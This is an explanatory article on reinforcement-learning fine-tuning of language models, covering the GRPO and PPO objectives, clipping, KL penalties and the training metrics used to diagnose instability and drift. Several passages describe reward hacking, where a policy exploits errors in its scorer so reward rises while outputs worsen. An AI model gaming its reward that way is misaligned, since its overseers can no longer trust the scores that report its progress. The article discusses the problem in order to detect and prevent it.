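# Training instabilities in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models and how practitioners diagnose them

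## What happens in one step of RL fine-tuning?

Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) on trillions of tokens of text. Usually, supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate good example responses. In the RL stage, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimiser makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. Developers use this stage to fit models to human preferences and, increasingly since DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, to train reasoning in mathematics and code.

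These runs can go wrong in ways that are hard to trace. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The team's first run with a standard algorithm scored 30 points on the AIME mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same base model. The team attributed the gap to a loss of variety in the responses, noise in the reward and general instability. Seeing where such problems arise requires following a single training step in order.

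### The objective

The model in training is the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole response $y$ gives $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the probability of that response. The *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of an earlier policy, usually the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the quantity that training should maximise as

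$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$, and $\beta\ge 0$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that movement:

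$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree. A response that is 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model adds $\log 100\approx 4.6$ times its probability under the policy. The divergence is infinite if the policy can produce a response to which the reference model assigns zero probability. Because the policy is the first argument and supplies the weights, this is the *reverse* KL. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so training systems estimate the divergence from samples.

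*Entropy* measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are. It is defined as $H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. With two possible tokens, entropy is 0.69 if each has a probability of 50%, and 0.06 if the probabilities are 99% and 1%. Entropy doesn't depend on the reference model, so a policy can have low entropy and still be close to its starting point if the starting point had similarly low entropy.

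### Sampling, scoring and advantages

A step begins with the policy writing responses, called *rollouts*, to a batch of prompts. The number and length of rollouts vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the GRPO algorithm, sampled 64 responses per question with a maximum of 1,024 tokens. DAPO uses 512 prompts with 16 responses each and allows up to 20,480 tokens per response. Generating rollouts is often the slowest part of training, so many systems use a separate program, the *generator*, designed only to sample quickly, while the *trainer* computes the gradients.

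Next comes the score. A *reward model* is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into one number. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, of which a person preferred one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual loss for such a pair as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

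with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response. The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in score into a probability: a response that scores 2 points above its rival has, according to the model, an 88% chance of being the preferred one. Only differences enter the loss. The score therefore has no natural zero, and nothing pins down the score of a text unlike any that the annotators compared.

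A *verifiable reward* comes from a program instead of a learned judge. The program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the generated code against tests. DAPO gives 1 for an answer equivalent to the true one and −1 for anything else. It uses a rule because policies learn to exploit the errors of reward models, a problem called reward hacking. Rules have errors too. A checker may misread a correct formula in an unusual format, so DAPO rewrote its problems to make every answer an integer. A check on the final answer also gives full marks to bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer.

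The raw reward is a poor guide for learning, since 0.9 is a good result on a hard prompt and an ordinary one on an easy prompt. The *advantage* is how much better a response or token did than expected. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the choice of token leaves the average gradient as it was and reduces its scatter, as Wang and colleagues derive. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation) the baseline usually comes from a *value function*, a second network that predicts the reward from the partial response, so that each token gets its own advantage. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops this network and compares $G$ responses to the same prompt with one another:

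$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If four responses to one arithmetic problem receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation produces ±0.87.) DAPO's reward scale of 1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because the division removes the scale. Every token in the first response receives an advantage of +1, whether it is part of the decisive step or just a comma.

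If the four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. A correct response therefore gets more weight when correct responses are rare in its group. If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal for GRPO.

### The probability ratio and the clip

Because rollouts are expensive, a trainer may make several updates from one batch. DAPO splits its 8,192 responses into 16 portions and updates the weights after each, so the policy that learns from the last portion is already 15 updates away from the one that wrote it. The *probability ratio* keeps account of the change, token by token:

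$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$ are the weights at the time of sampling and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before position $t$. The ratio starts at 1. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put a limit on how far it pays to move it:

$$L^{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

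The loss has a minus sign because optimisers minimise. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common choice $\varepsilon=0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose a token in the first of the four responses had probability 0.40 when the policy sampled it, and its advantage is +1. After an update or two, the probability is 0.44, the ratio is 1.10, and the gradient still pushes upward. Some updates later, the probability is 0.50 and the ratio is 1.25, which is past the limit of 1.20. The objective takes the smaller of the two values, 1.20, which is constant and so has no gradient. From a probability of 0.48 upward, this token's term in the objective therefore stops raising its probability. Gradients from other tokens may still raise it further, because all tokens share the same weights, and clipping does not bring it back down.

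What happens outside the range depends on the sign of the advantage:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of this token's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.20 | none |
| +1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | raises its probability |
| −1 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −1.20 | −1.25 | lowers its probability |
| −1 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.80 | −0.80 | none |

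A token loses its gradient only if its probability has already moved far enough in the favoured direction, so a token whose probability has moved the wrong way keeps its gradient.

The original evidence for clipping is strong, but it comes from simulated robotics. Schulman and colleagues trained small networks on seven tasks, three times each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39. The last average is negative because of one task, on which training ended far below random behaviour. For language models, there is also a theoretical reason to keep the ratio near 1. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) treats the token-by-token loss as a first-order approximation to the reward of the whole response, an approximation that is likely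 to hold only while the policy stays close to the one that produced the rollouts.

Some runs don't rely on the clip. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch of rollouts, which is also the default in Hugging Face's open-source *GRPO Trainer*. The ratio is then still 1 when the trainer computes the gradient, so the clip has no effect.

GRPO puts the pieces together in one loss:

$$L^{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta)=-\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{i,t}\Big],$$

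where $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens and $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{i,t}$ is an estimate of the KL divergence at one token. PPO for language models usually subtracts such an estimate from the reward instead, before it computes advantages. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04; the default at Hugging Face is now 0, which switches the term off.

The clip and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves, but they compare it with different models. The clip compares the policy with its own version from a few updates ago, which changes with every new batch, while the KL penalty compares it with a fixed reference model. A policy can therefore stay within the clip range for a thousand steps and still end up very far from where it began.

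The trainer now changes the weights by a small amount (the learning rate is $10^{-6}$ in both *DeepSeekMath* and DAPO) and sends the new weights to the generator, which starts on the next batch. Even with identical weights, the trainer and generator may give the same token slightly different probabilities, as *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) points out.

### Why errors can grow

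Supervised training uses fixed data. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) adds that its error signal is immediate and tied to a single decision, whereas GRPO spreads one score over thousands of tokens. The larger difference is that in RL the model writes its own training data. Suppose 1% of the examples in a fixed dataset contain a flaw, such as a pointless repetition. The standard supervised loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in its data, so the flaw settles at about 1% of the model's responses, and mistakes in different directions largely cancel.

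Suppose the same model is now trained by RL with a scorer that gives slightly higher scores to responses containing the repetition, and that each step multiplies the odds of the repetition by 1.1, a figure chosen only for illustration. The repetition would appear in 54% of responses after 50 steps and 99% after 100. Each update puts more repetitive responses into the next batch, and nothing in the data counteracts the increase.

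The loop can correct some errors instead of amplifying them. If the scorer detects a mistake, the mistake receives a negative advantage soon after the policy starts making it. A fixed dataset cannot provide this feedback for mistakes it does not contain. The dangerous errors are those the reward does not penalize and those in the gradient computation itself.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses models that train repeatedly on text from their own predecessors, and finds that a relatively small amount of real data is enough of a fixed anchor to stabilise them. If a share $\alpha$ of each new dataset is real, the model's deviation from the real data is multiplied by $1-\alpha$ each round, so it does not shrink at all when $\alpha=0$. The analogy with RL is loose, since that setting has no reward. An RL batch normally contains no real responses, so the fixed anchors are the prompts,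 the scorer and, if $\beta$ is above zero, the reference model.

Developers describe this kind of growth in their own runs. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), which covers two models that reason about images and text, reports that starting data with many meaningless chains of reasoning made the later RL stage severely unstable or caused it to collapse. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), which covers a model with about a trillion parameters, traces a plateau in benchmark scores to minor disagreements between trainer and generator that grew during training.

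### What counts as instability

Instability here means a lasting loss of reward or of output quality. Reward alone is not a sufficient criterion because it can rise while the responses get worse. Wang and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised the policy against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed early in training but diverged at high reward, where the reward model used to train the policy scored it higher than the other did.

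A single low test score is weak evidence of a training problem, because scores vary by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly, its score will have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across repeated runs, even with no change in its weights. Averaging 32 runs, as DAPO does for its AIME evaluation, reduces this to under 2 points.

Slow learning is harder to distinguish from failure, because a healthy run can also have a flat reward curve. *R³L* (2026) compares its own training method with GRPO on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the model acts through text commands. GRPO improved around step 100 but then stalled at a reward of about 0.4, with growing drift and irregular gradients. The new method started more slowly and would have looked worse at step 100, but its reward rose quickly after step 120 and reached about 0.9.

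*M-GRPO* (2025) reports a clear case of lasting loss of performance in training without known answers, where the reward comes from the model's own outputs. The baseline method, SRT, improved and then crashed, so its users would have to select the best checkpoint from before the crash by hand. SRT's final checkpoint did far worse than the stabilised method's on all six reasoning benchmarks.

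## Which signals do practitioners log, and what does each one show?

A user has to watch the numbers that the training program logs after each step to catch a crash as it happens. The GRPO program in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, logs about twenty. The loss is one of the least useful, though newcomers tend to check it first. With one update per batch, every probability ratio is 1 and the advantages in each group average to zero, so the main part of the GRPO loss is zero whatever the policy has learned, leaving only the KL term.

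The forum reply *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* works through one run, where multiplying the final KL of 0.00055 by a $\beta$ of 0.04 gives 0.000022, almost exactly the logged loss. The gradient norm stayed between about 0.06 and 0.12, so the weights were still changing. A Manning textbook chapter treats the loss as little more than a sanity check.

### Reward, its spread and held-out accuracy

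The mean reward is the average score of all responses in the batch. If correct answers score 1 and incorrect ones score 0, it is the share of correct answers. The mean normally rises unevenly and then flattens. *Training Stability & Debugging*, a guide to the open-source training tool Axolotl, says the mean should exceed 0.15 within 20 steps and eventually reach 0.3 to 0.8, depending on the task. A mean stuck at 0 suggests a broken reward function or a task that is too hard. A rising mean can come from either real progress or reward hacking.

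If the reward is a sum of several parts, the total can hide changes in the individual parts. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026) describes a common pattern in which the formatting reward reaches its maximum early while other parts are still changing. In PPO, the KL penalty is one of these parts, so the raw score can rise while the penalised reward falls. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* logs both and advises users to check that the penalised reward keeps rising.

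GRPO learns only from differences within a group, which makes the spread as important as the mean. With $\sigma_i$ as the standard deviation of rewards in group $i$ and $B$ as the number of groups, two summaries are useful:

$$\bar\sigma=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sigma_i,\qquad z=\frac1B\,\big|\{i:\sigma_i=0\}\big|.$$

The share of zero-variance groups, $z$, normally grows as the policy learns to solve the easier prompts. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for image-generating models, lists a $z$ that stays above 0.5 as a warning sign and a falling $\bar\sigma$ as an earlier one. Axolotl's guidance treats any $z$ below 0.8 as acceptable.

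Neither limit is adjusted for group size. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, all $G$ responses get the same reward with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For $p=0.95$, that is 66% with 8 responses and 44% with 16, so the same policy can be on either side of the 0.5 limit. With 8 responses, the probability is also 66% for $p=0.05$, so $z$ alone cannot distinguish prompts the policy usually solves from those it usually fails, but the mean reward can.

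The name `reward_std` can mislead because training frameworks compute it differently. SWIFT computes it within each group and then averages, whereas Hugging Face computes it over the whole batch. If a batch has two prompts, one with only correct responses and one with only wrong ones, the batch-wide figure is 0.5 and the within-group figure is 0. Von Csefalvay recommends TRL's `reward_std` as a measure of within-group spread, but by Hugging Face's definition it could stay at 0.5 in a run that has stopped learning.

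Held-out accuracy is the share of problems outside the training set that the model answers correctly. It normally rises with the training reward, though often by less. If the reward keeps rising while held-out accuracy stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the scorer or memorising the training prompts. For tasks without a single correct answer, a judge can compare responses instead. In Hugging Face's test of PPO on summarisation, GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's summaries 64.7% of the time, against 33.0% for the supervised starting point. Such tests are slow and noisy, so practitioners usually run them much less often than every training step. Tests that reuse the training scorer also share its errors.

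### KL to the reference and KL to the sampling policy

The log entry for the KL to the reference is usually an average over the $N$ tokens in the batch. Its simplest form is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The KL divergence from the reference model starts near 0 and grows slowly. A fast rise means that the policy is moving away from the reference model quickly, but doesn't show whether the policy is improving. The curve can also stay flat while the reward falls. Axolotl gives 0 to 0.5 as healthy and warns above 2.0. Hugging Face's GRPO program logs the value only if $\beta$ is above zero, so a run with the default settings does not record it.

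These KL values are hard to interpret without the response length. They are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A KL of 0.01 nats per token looks negligible, but over 2,000 tokens it adds up to 20 nats. A typical response is then $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. Over the same length, Axolotl's upper limit of 0.5 would amount to 1,000 nats.

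The KL divergence between the current policy and the policy that generated the batch measures how far the updates on that batch have moved the policy. It should be small and return to about zero with each new batch. A sharp rise suggests that the updates are too large. Like the clip, it does not catch slow drift over many batches.

The metric names in RL libraries make it easy to confuse KL divergence from the reference model with KL divergence between consecutive policies. Hugging Face's PPO program logs the first as `objective/kl` and the second as `policy/approxkl_avg`. In verl, another widely used RL library, `actor/ppo_kl` also compares the old and new policies, according to the SWE-RL documentation. The monitoring code in *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) puts both Hugging Face metrics into one history and applies a single limit of 0.5.

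Before the first weight update, the KL to the sampling policy should be zero, so practitioners can use the first step to test the code. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls* describes a bug in which the mean probability ratio was 0.99996 at that point and both the KL and the clip fraction were too high. The program had stored its samples at a lower precision than it used to compute their probabilities.

### Entropy

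Logged entropy is normally the average of $H$ over all token positions. Computing it exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Averaging $-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ over the sampled tokens takes less compute and gives an estimate with the same expected value. NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* uses a version of this estimate, corrected for differences between trainer and generator. NVIDIA considers it good enough for spotting entropy collapse but too rough to train on.

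Axolotl treats a gradual decline in entropy from 0.3–0.6 as normal, and values below 0.01 or above 1.0 as warning signs. Low entropy is ambiguous, because a policy that has learned the right answers also becomes more certain. Average entropy can also hide a loss of variety at the few points where the response could take another direction, because the average includes many tokens that leave almost no choice, such as the second half of a word.

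Hugging Face's PPO program logs entropy both as an average over tokens (`policy/entropy_avg`) and as a sum over each response (`objective/entropy`). For a 200-token response at 0.3 nats per token, the average is 0.3 and the sum is 60. If responses become twice as long, the sum doubles even if the policy is just as certain of each token.

### Clip fraction, probability ratio and gradient norm

The clip fraction is the share of tokens for which clipping sets the gradient to zero. Axolotl's guidance is that a clip fraction below 10% is healthy and one above 30% is a warning. Von Csefalvay also sets the upper limit at 30%, and he adds a lower limit of 1%, below which updates may be too small. A run with one update per batch always falls below that limit because its clip fraction is zero.

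A high clip fraction suggests that the learning rate is too high or that there are too many updates per batch. It does not measure how far each ratio is outside the clipping range, so a ratio of 1.21 counts as much as a ratio of 50. It also leaves out tokens whose probability has moved in the wrong direction.

The mean probability ratio is less informative than it looks. Hugging Face advises that it should stay around 1.0 and that values such as 2.0 or 0.1 mean drastic updates. For tokens sampled from the old policy, however, the expected ratio is always 1:

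$$\sum_v \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(v)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(v)}=\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)=1.$$

If two equally likely tokens shift to 99% and 1%, their ratios of new to old probability are 1.98 and 0.02, and the average is still 1. In training the average is only approximately 1, because the trainer fits the new policy to the same tokens. So although a mean far from 1 is a serious warning sign, a mean close to 1 is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

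The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector over all weights, $\lVert g\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}$. In Axolotl, the expected range is 0.001 to 1.0, with an occasional 0 when every group in a batch has zero variance, and values above 10 are considered unstable. The logged value is the norm before gradient clipping, which scales any gradient longer than a set limit down to that limit. The limit is usually 1.0 in Axolotl and is also 1.0 in verl's *Config Explanation*, so a gradient of norm 10 shrinks tenfold before the update. Clipping does not change the gradient's direction, which is a problem if a few extreme tokens determine that direction. The norm alone does not identify those tokens.

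### Response length and the length limit

Mean response length should settle at whatever the task requires. According to Axolotl, a steady climb to the maximum may indicate reward hacking, though part of a rise may be real learning on problems that need long reasoning. A steady fall may mean that short answers avoid penalties. Von Csefalvay suggests measuring response lengths before RL begins and investigating if the mean changes by more than 30%.

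The share of responses that hit the token limit needs its own curve. Axolotl's healthy range is below 30% and its warning threshold is 80%, while von Csefalvay considers 20% high. If half the responses finish at an average of 500 tokens and the other half are cut off at 2,000, the overall mean is 1,250. Hugging Face logs both the overall mean and the mean for finished responses, and a wide gap between them shows that truncation is affecting the results.

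Truncation also distorts the reward. Von Csefalvay points out that a truncated program may fail to compile and score zero even if it was heading towards a correct solution. This trains the policy to write shorter responses. He recommends comparing the rewards of truncated and finished responses.

### Explained variance of the value function

PPO with a value function has one more component that can fail. With $R$ as the observed return (the reward still to come from a given token) and $V$ as the prediction, the usual measure is

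$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

If the returns have a variance of 0.25 and the value function's errors have a variance of 0.05, the explained variance is 0.8. At 0, the value function predicts returns no better than a constant would, and below 0 it does worse. *Training Metrics*, from the RL library RLinf, says that values closer to 1 are better. Explained variance normally rises as the value function learns, and a lasting fall suggests that the advantages are becoming unreliable.

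Explained variance does not detect a constant error. If every prediction is exactly 5 too high, the errors have no variance and explained variance is a perfect 1. The value loss, typically the mean squared error, reveals this offset. According to an older Hugging Face page, the value loss spikes or becomes undefined when training goes badly. Explained variance can also be high only because the value model predicts which prompts are easy, even if it cannot tell a good step from a bad one.

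### The gap between trainer and generator

For each sampled token, let $\delta_t=\log\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}(y_t)$ be the gap between the log-probabilities from the two programs. It should be close to zero. Libraries summarise it differently and set very different limits:

- NVIDIA averages $e^{|\delta_t|}$ and sees a problem if the excess over 1 climbs steeply past 1–2%. It also averages $e^{\delta_t}-\delta_t-1$, an estimate of KL(generator ‖ trainer), and accepts values below 0.001.
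- Axolotl accepts a mean log-probability difference below 0.1 and warns above 1.0.
- Li, in *Rollout Correction*, part of verl's documentation, warns when the same KL exceeds 0.1, a hundred times NVIDIA's limit.

For small gaps, $e^{\delta}-\delta-1$ is about $\delta^2/2$, so a gap of 0.1 on every token gives a KL of 0.005. That is at the edge of Axolotl's healthy range, five times NVIDIA's limit and far below Li's. Li's metrics also include responses generated with older weights, where a larger gap is normal, which may explain part of the difference between the limits.

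Li also monitors the weights $w_t=e^{\delta_t}$, which a trainer can use to correct for the gap. Their mean should be 1, for the same reason as the mean probability ratio. A mean outside 0.5–2.0 often indicates a bookkeeping error, and Li's first advice in that case is to check whether the program records and passes on the generator's probabilities correctly. The *effective sample size* is the share of the batch that still counts once the weights are unequal. SWIFT defines it as

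$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2\big]}.$$

If the mean weight is 1, this equals $1/(1+\mathrm{Var}(w))$. Li's warning for a standard deviation above 1 therefore corresponds to an effective sample size below 0.5. nano-verl's *Rollout Importance Sampling* lists values above 0.5 as ideal. Li's separate warning at an effective sample size of 0.3 applies only once the variance reaches about 2.3. SWIFT can log these quantities without applying any correction, so practitioners can monitor the gap without changing the training.

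### Why averages mislead

NVIDIA describes a rare token that the generator gave a log-probability of about −5 and the trainer about −15. This token contributes 9 to the estimate of KL(generator ‖ trainer) and 22,015 to the estimate of KL(trainer ‖ generator). In a batch of a million tokens that otherwise agree, the first average would be 0.000009, far below NVIDIA's limit of 0.001, and the second would be 0.022, which is 22 times the limit.

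An average can miss a small group of extreme tokens. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) tracked the 95th percentile of the absolute per-token log-ratio in agents that call external tools, measuring text before and after tool calls separately. The percentile was steady or falling in text-only contexts but grew throughout training after tool calls, even though average loss, reward and entropy were stable. Constraining the tools' outputs suppressed the growth. The experiments were small and short, and Microsoft claims only to have found the pattern, not any particular threshold.

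Percentiles can also miss large changes in a small share of tokens. If 1,000 tokens in a batch of a million have a log-ratio of 3, meaning that their probability has changed by a factor of about 20, they add only 0.003 to the mean and don't affect the 95th or 99th percentile. The maximum reveals them, which is one reason Li logs the minimum and maximum weight. However, the maximum tends to grow with the number of tokens, so it is comparable only between batches of similar size.

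The logged values also depend on how they are averaged. If one response has 10 tokens with a KL of 0.1 each and another has 1,000 tokens with a KL of 0.01 each, averaging over all tokens gives about 0.011, while averaging within each response first and then across responses gives 0.055. In NVIDIA's program, one setting switches both the loss and the KL penalty between these two methods, so changing it can make either curve jump even though the policy hasn't changed.

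### Ranges and names in library documentation

All these ranges are rules of thumb. Axolotl gives no experiments to support its ranges. For stale data, the table in its guide recommends lengthening the interval between weight transfers to the generator, but the text recommends shortening it, which is correct because it gives the generator newer weights. A healthy earlier run with the same model, task and software is a better standard than any published limit.

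Borrowing limits for a metric is especially risky when libraries use the same name for different things. Across RLinf and WalkingLabs' *B.4 Training Metrics Glossary*, "clip ratio" and its variants have at least four meanings, and "entropy loss" has two.

| Name | Source | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| `clip_ratio/region_mean` | Hugging Face | share of tokens that the objective clips |
| `completions/clipped_ratio` | Hugging Face | share of responses that hit the length limit |
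| `clip_ratio` | verl | a setting, the clipping range $\varepsilon$ |
| `clipped_ratio` | RLinf | mean probability ratio after clipping |
| `entropy_loss` | RLinf | entropy of the policy |
| `entropy_loss` | WalkingLabs | entropy term in the loss |

In the next table, numerical limits come from Axolotl unless the row names another source.

| Signal | Normal behaviour | Warning | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
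| Mean reward | uneven rise, then plateau | stays at 0, or a lasting fall | reward hacking also raises it |
| Reward spread within groups | above 0, shrinks as prompts become easy | steady fall towards 0 | does not separate solved from hopeless prompts |
| Share of zero-variance groups | grows slowly, below 0.8 | 1.0 on every step; above 0.5 for verl-omni | depends on group size |
| Held-out accuracy | rises with training reward | falls while training reward rises | noisy, infrequent |
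| KL to the reference | slow growth from 0, up to 0.5 | above 2.0, or a sudden rise | hides response length and rare extreme tokens |
| KL to the sampling policy | near 0, restarts with each batch | sharp rise; nonzero before the first update | slow drift over many batches |
| Entropy | gradual decline, 0.05–0.5 | below 0.01 or above 1.0 | certainty may be justified |
| Clip fraction | below 0.1; 0 with one update per batch | above 0.3 | ignores the size of the ratio |
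| Gradient norm | 0.001–1.0 | regularly above 10 | does not locate the cause |
| Response length | settles at what the task needs | steady climb to the limit | a mean can hide a mix of very short and very long responses |
| Share that hits the length limit | below 0.3 | above 0.8 | does not show whether a response was nearly finished |
| Explained variance | rises towards 1 | lasting fall, or below 0 | constant errors |
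| Trainer–generator gap | KL below 0.001 for NVIDIA | spikes or an upward trend; KL above 0.1 for Li | the mean may miss rare tokens |

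## Why does the policy drift far from the reference model, and why does its text turn to gibberish?

A policy that earns more reward than the reference model has to differ from it, so some growth in KL is a normal result of training. With a verifiable reward, it is possible to calculate the smallest amount needed. Suppose the reference model solves a problem with probability $p$. Of all the policies that always solve it, the closest one keeps the correct responses in their old proportions and drops the rest. Each correct response becomes $1/p$ times as likely, which gives

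$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_{y\ \mathrm{correct}}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{p}\,\log\frac1p=\log\frac1p.$$

That is 2.3 nats for a problem the reference model solves 10% of the time, and 6.9 nats for one it solves once in a thousand attempts. Real runs usually drift further because all prompts share the same weights, so an update for one problem also changes the wording and length of responses to others.

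Drift can stay harmless even without a KL penalty. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's post-training course shows a healthy GRPO run with $\beta=0$, in which the open model OLMo-2-7B trained for about a million episodes. The reward climbed while the KL to the reference rose for a time and then fluctuated.

In a blow-up, KL accelerates while the reward gains little or nothing. Acceleration alone is ambiguous, because KL can also accelerate when a policy is steadily learning one thing. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved, so ten updates in the same direction produce about 100 times the KL of one update, while ten updates in unrelated directions produce about ten times the KL of one.

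If $\beta$ is above zero, the objective provides a better test. Each additional nat of KL lowers it by $\beta$, so the increase is justified only if it raises the mean reward by at least $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, an increase from 10 to 30 nats must raise the mean reward by at least 2 points, which is impossible if rewards lie between 0 and 1. If $\beta=0$, the objective has no KL penalty, and held-out accuracy is the best comparison.

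Published limits on KL suit short texts and are a poor guide for long ones. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends a KL between 0 and 10, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives 3 to 10. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded every run that ended above 20, because larger values had tended to come with repetitive reward hacking. The example settings in the FAQ cap responses at 32 tokens, and at that length a KL of 10 nats averages 0.31 per token. Over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning, the same 10 nats would average 0.001 per token, which many healthy runs exceed.

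### What makes KL accelerate

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists a high learning rate as the first cause of a KL explosion and suggests dividing the rate by 2 to 5, but it reports no runs to support this. The advice is plausible because KL grows roughly with the square of the update size, so halving an update cuts the KL it produces to about a quarter. If the learning rate is the cause, the KL to the sampling policy should also be high within single batches.

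A single batch with extreme advantages can cause a sudden spike, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends gradient clipping in that case. PPO on raw scores puts no limit on the size of an advantage. GRPO is partly protected because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which limits any advantage to $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 7.9 for a group of 64.

Reusing each batch many times also speeds up the drift. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues made four passes over every batch in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the OpenAI paper that brought this kind of training to pretrained language models. Clipping limits the movement within one batch, but these movements can compound across batches. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token's own gradient can raise its probability about 1.2-fold per batch. Fifty such increases multiply the probability by about 9,100, enough to raise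 it from 0.01% to 91%. With fewer passes, fewer tokens reach the limit in each batch, but the run needs more rollouts for the same number of updates.

A third cause is a $\beta$ that is too small for the scale of the reward. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If one response scores $\Delta r$ more than another, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between them by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 1 point gives a factor of about 22,000. If a developer rescales the reward from 0–1 to 0–10 without changing $\beta$, the same gap gives a factor of $e^{100}$, and the penalty hardly restrains the policy. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this by normalising the reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's samples.

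GRPO avoids the problem by rescaling rewards within each group, but this gives a group whose rewards differ by only 0.01 as much weight relative to the penalty as one whose rewards differ by 1.

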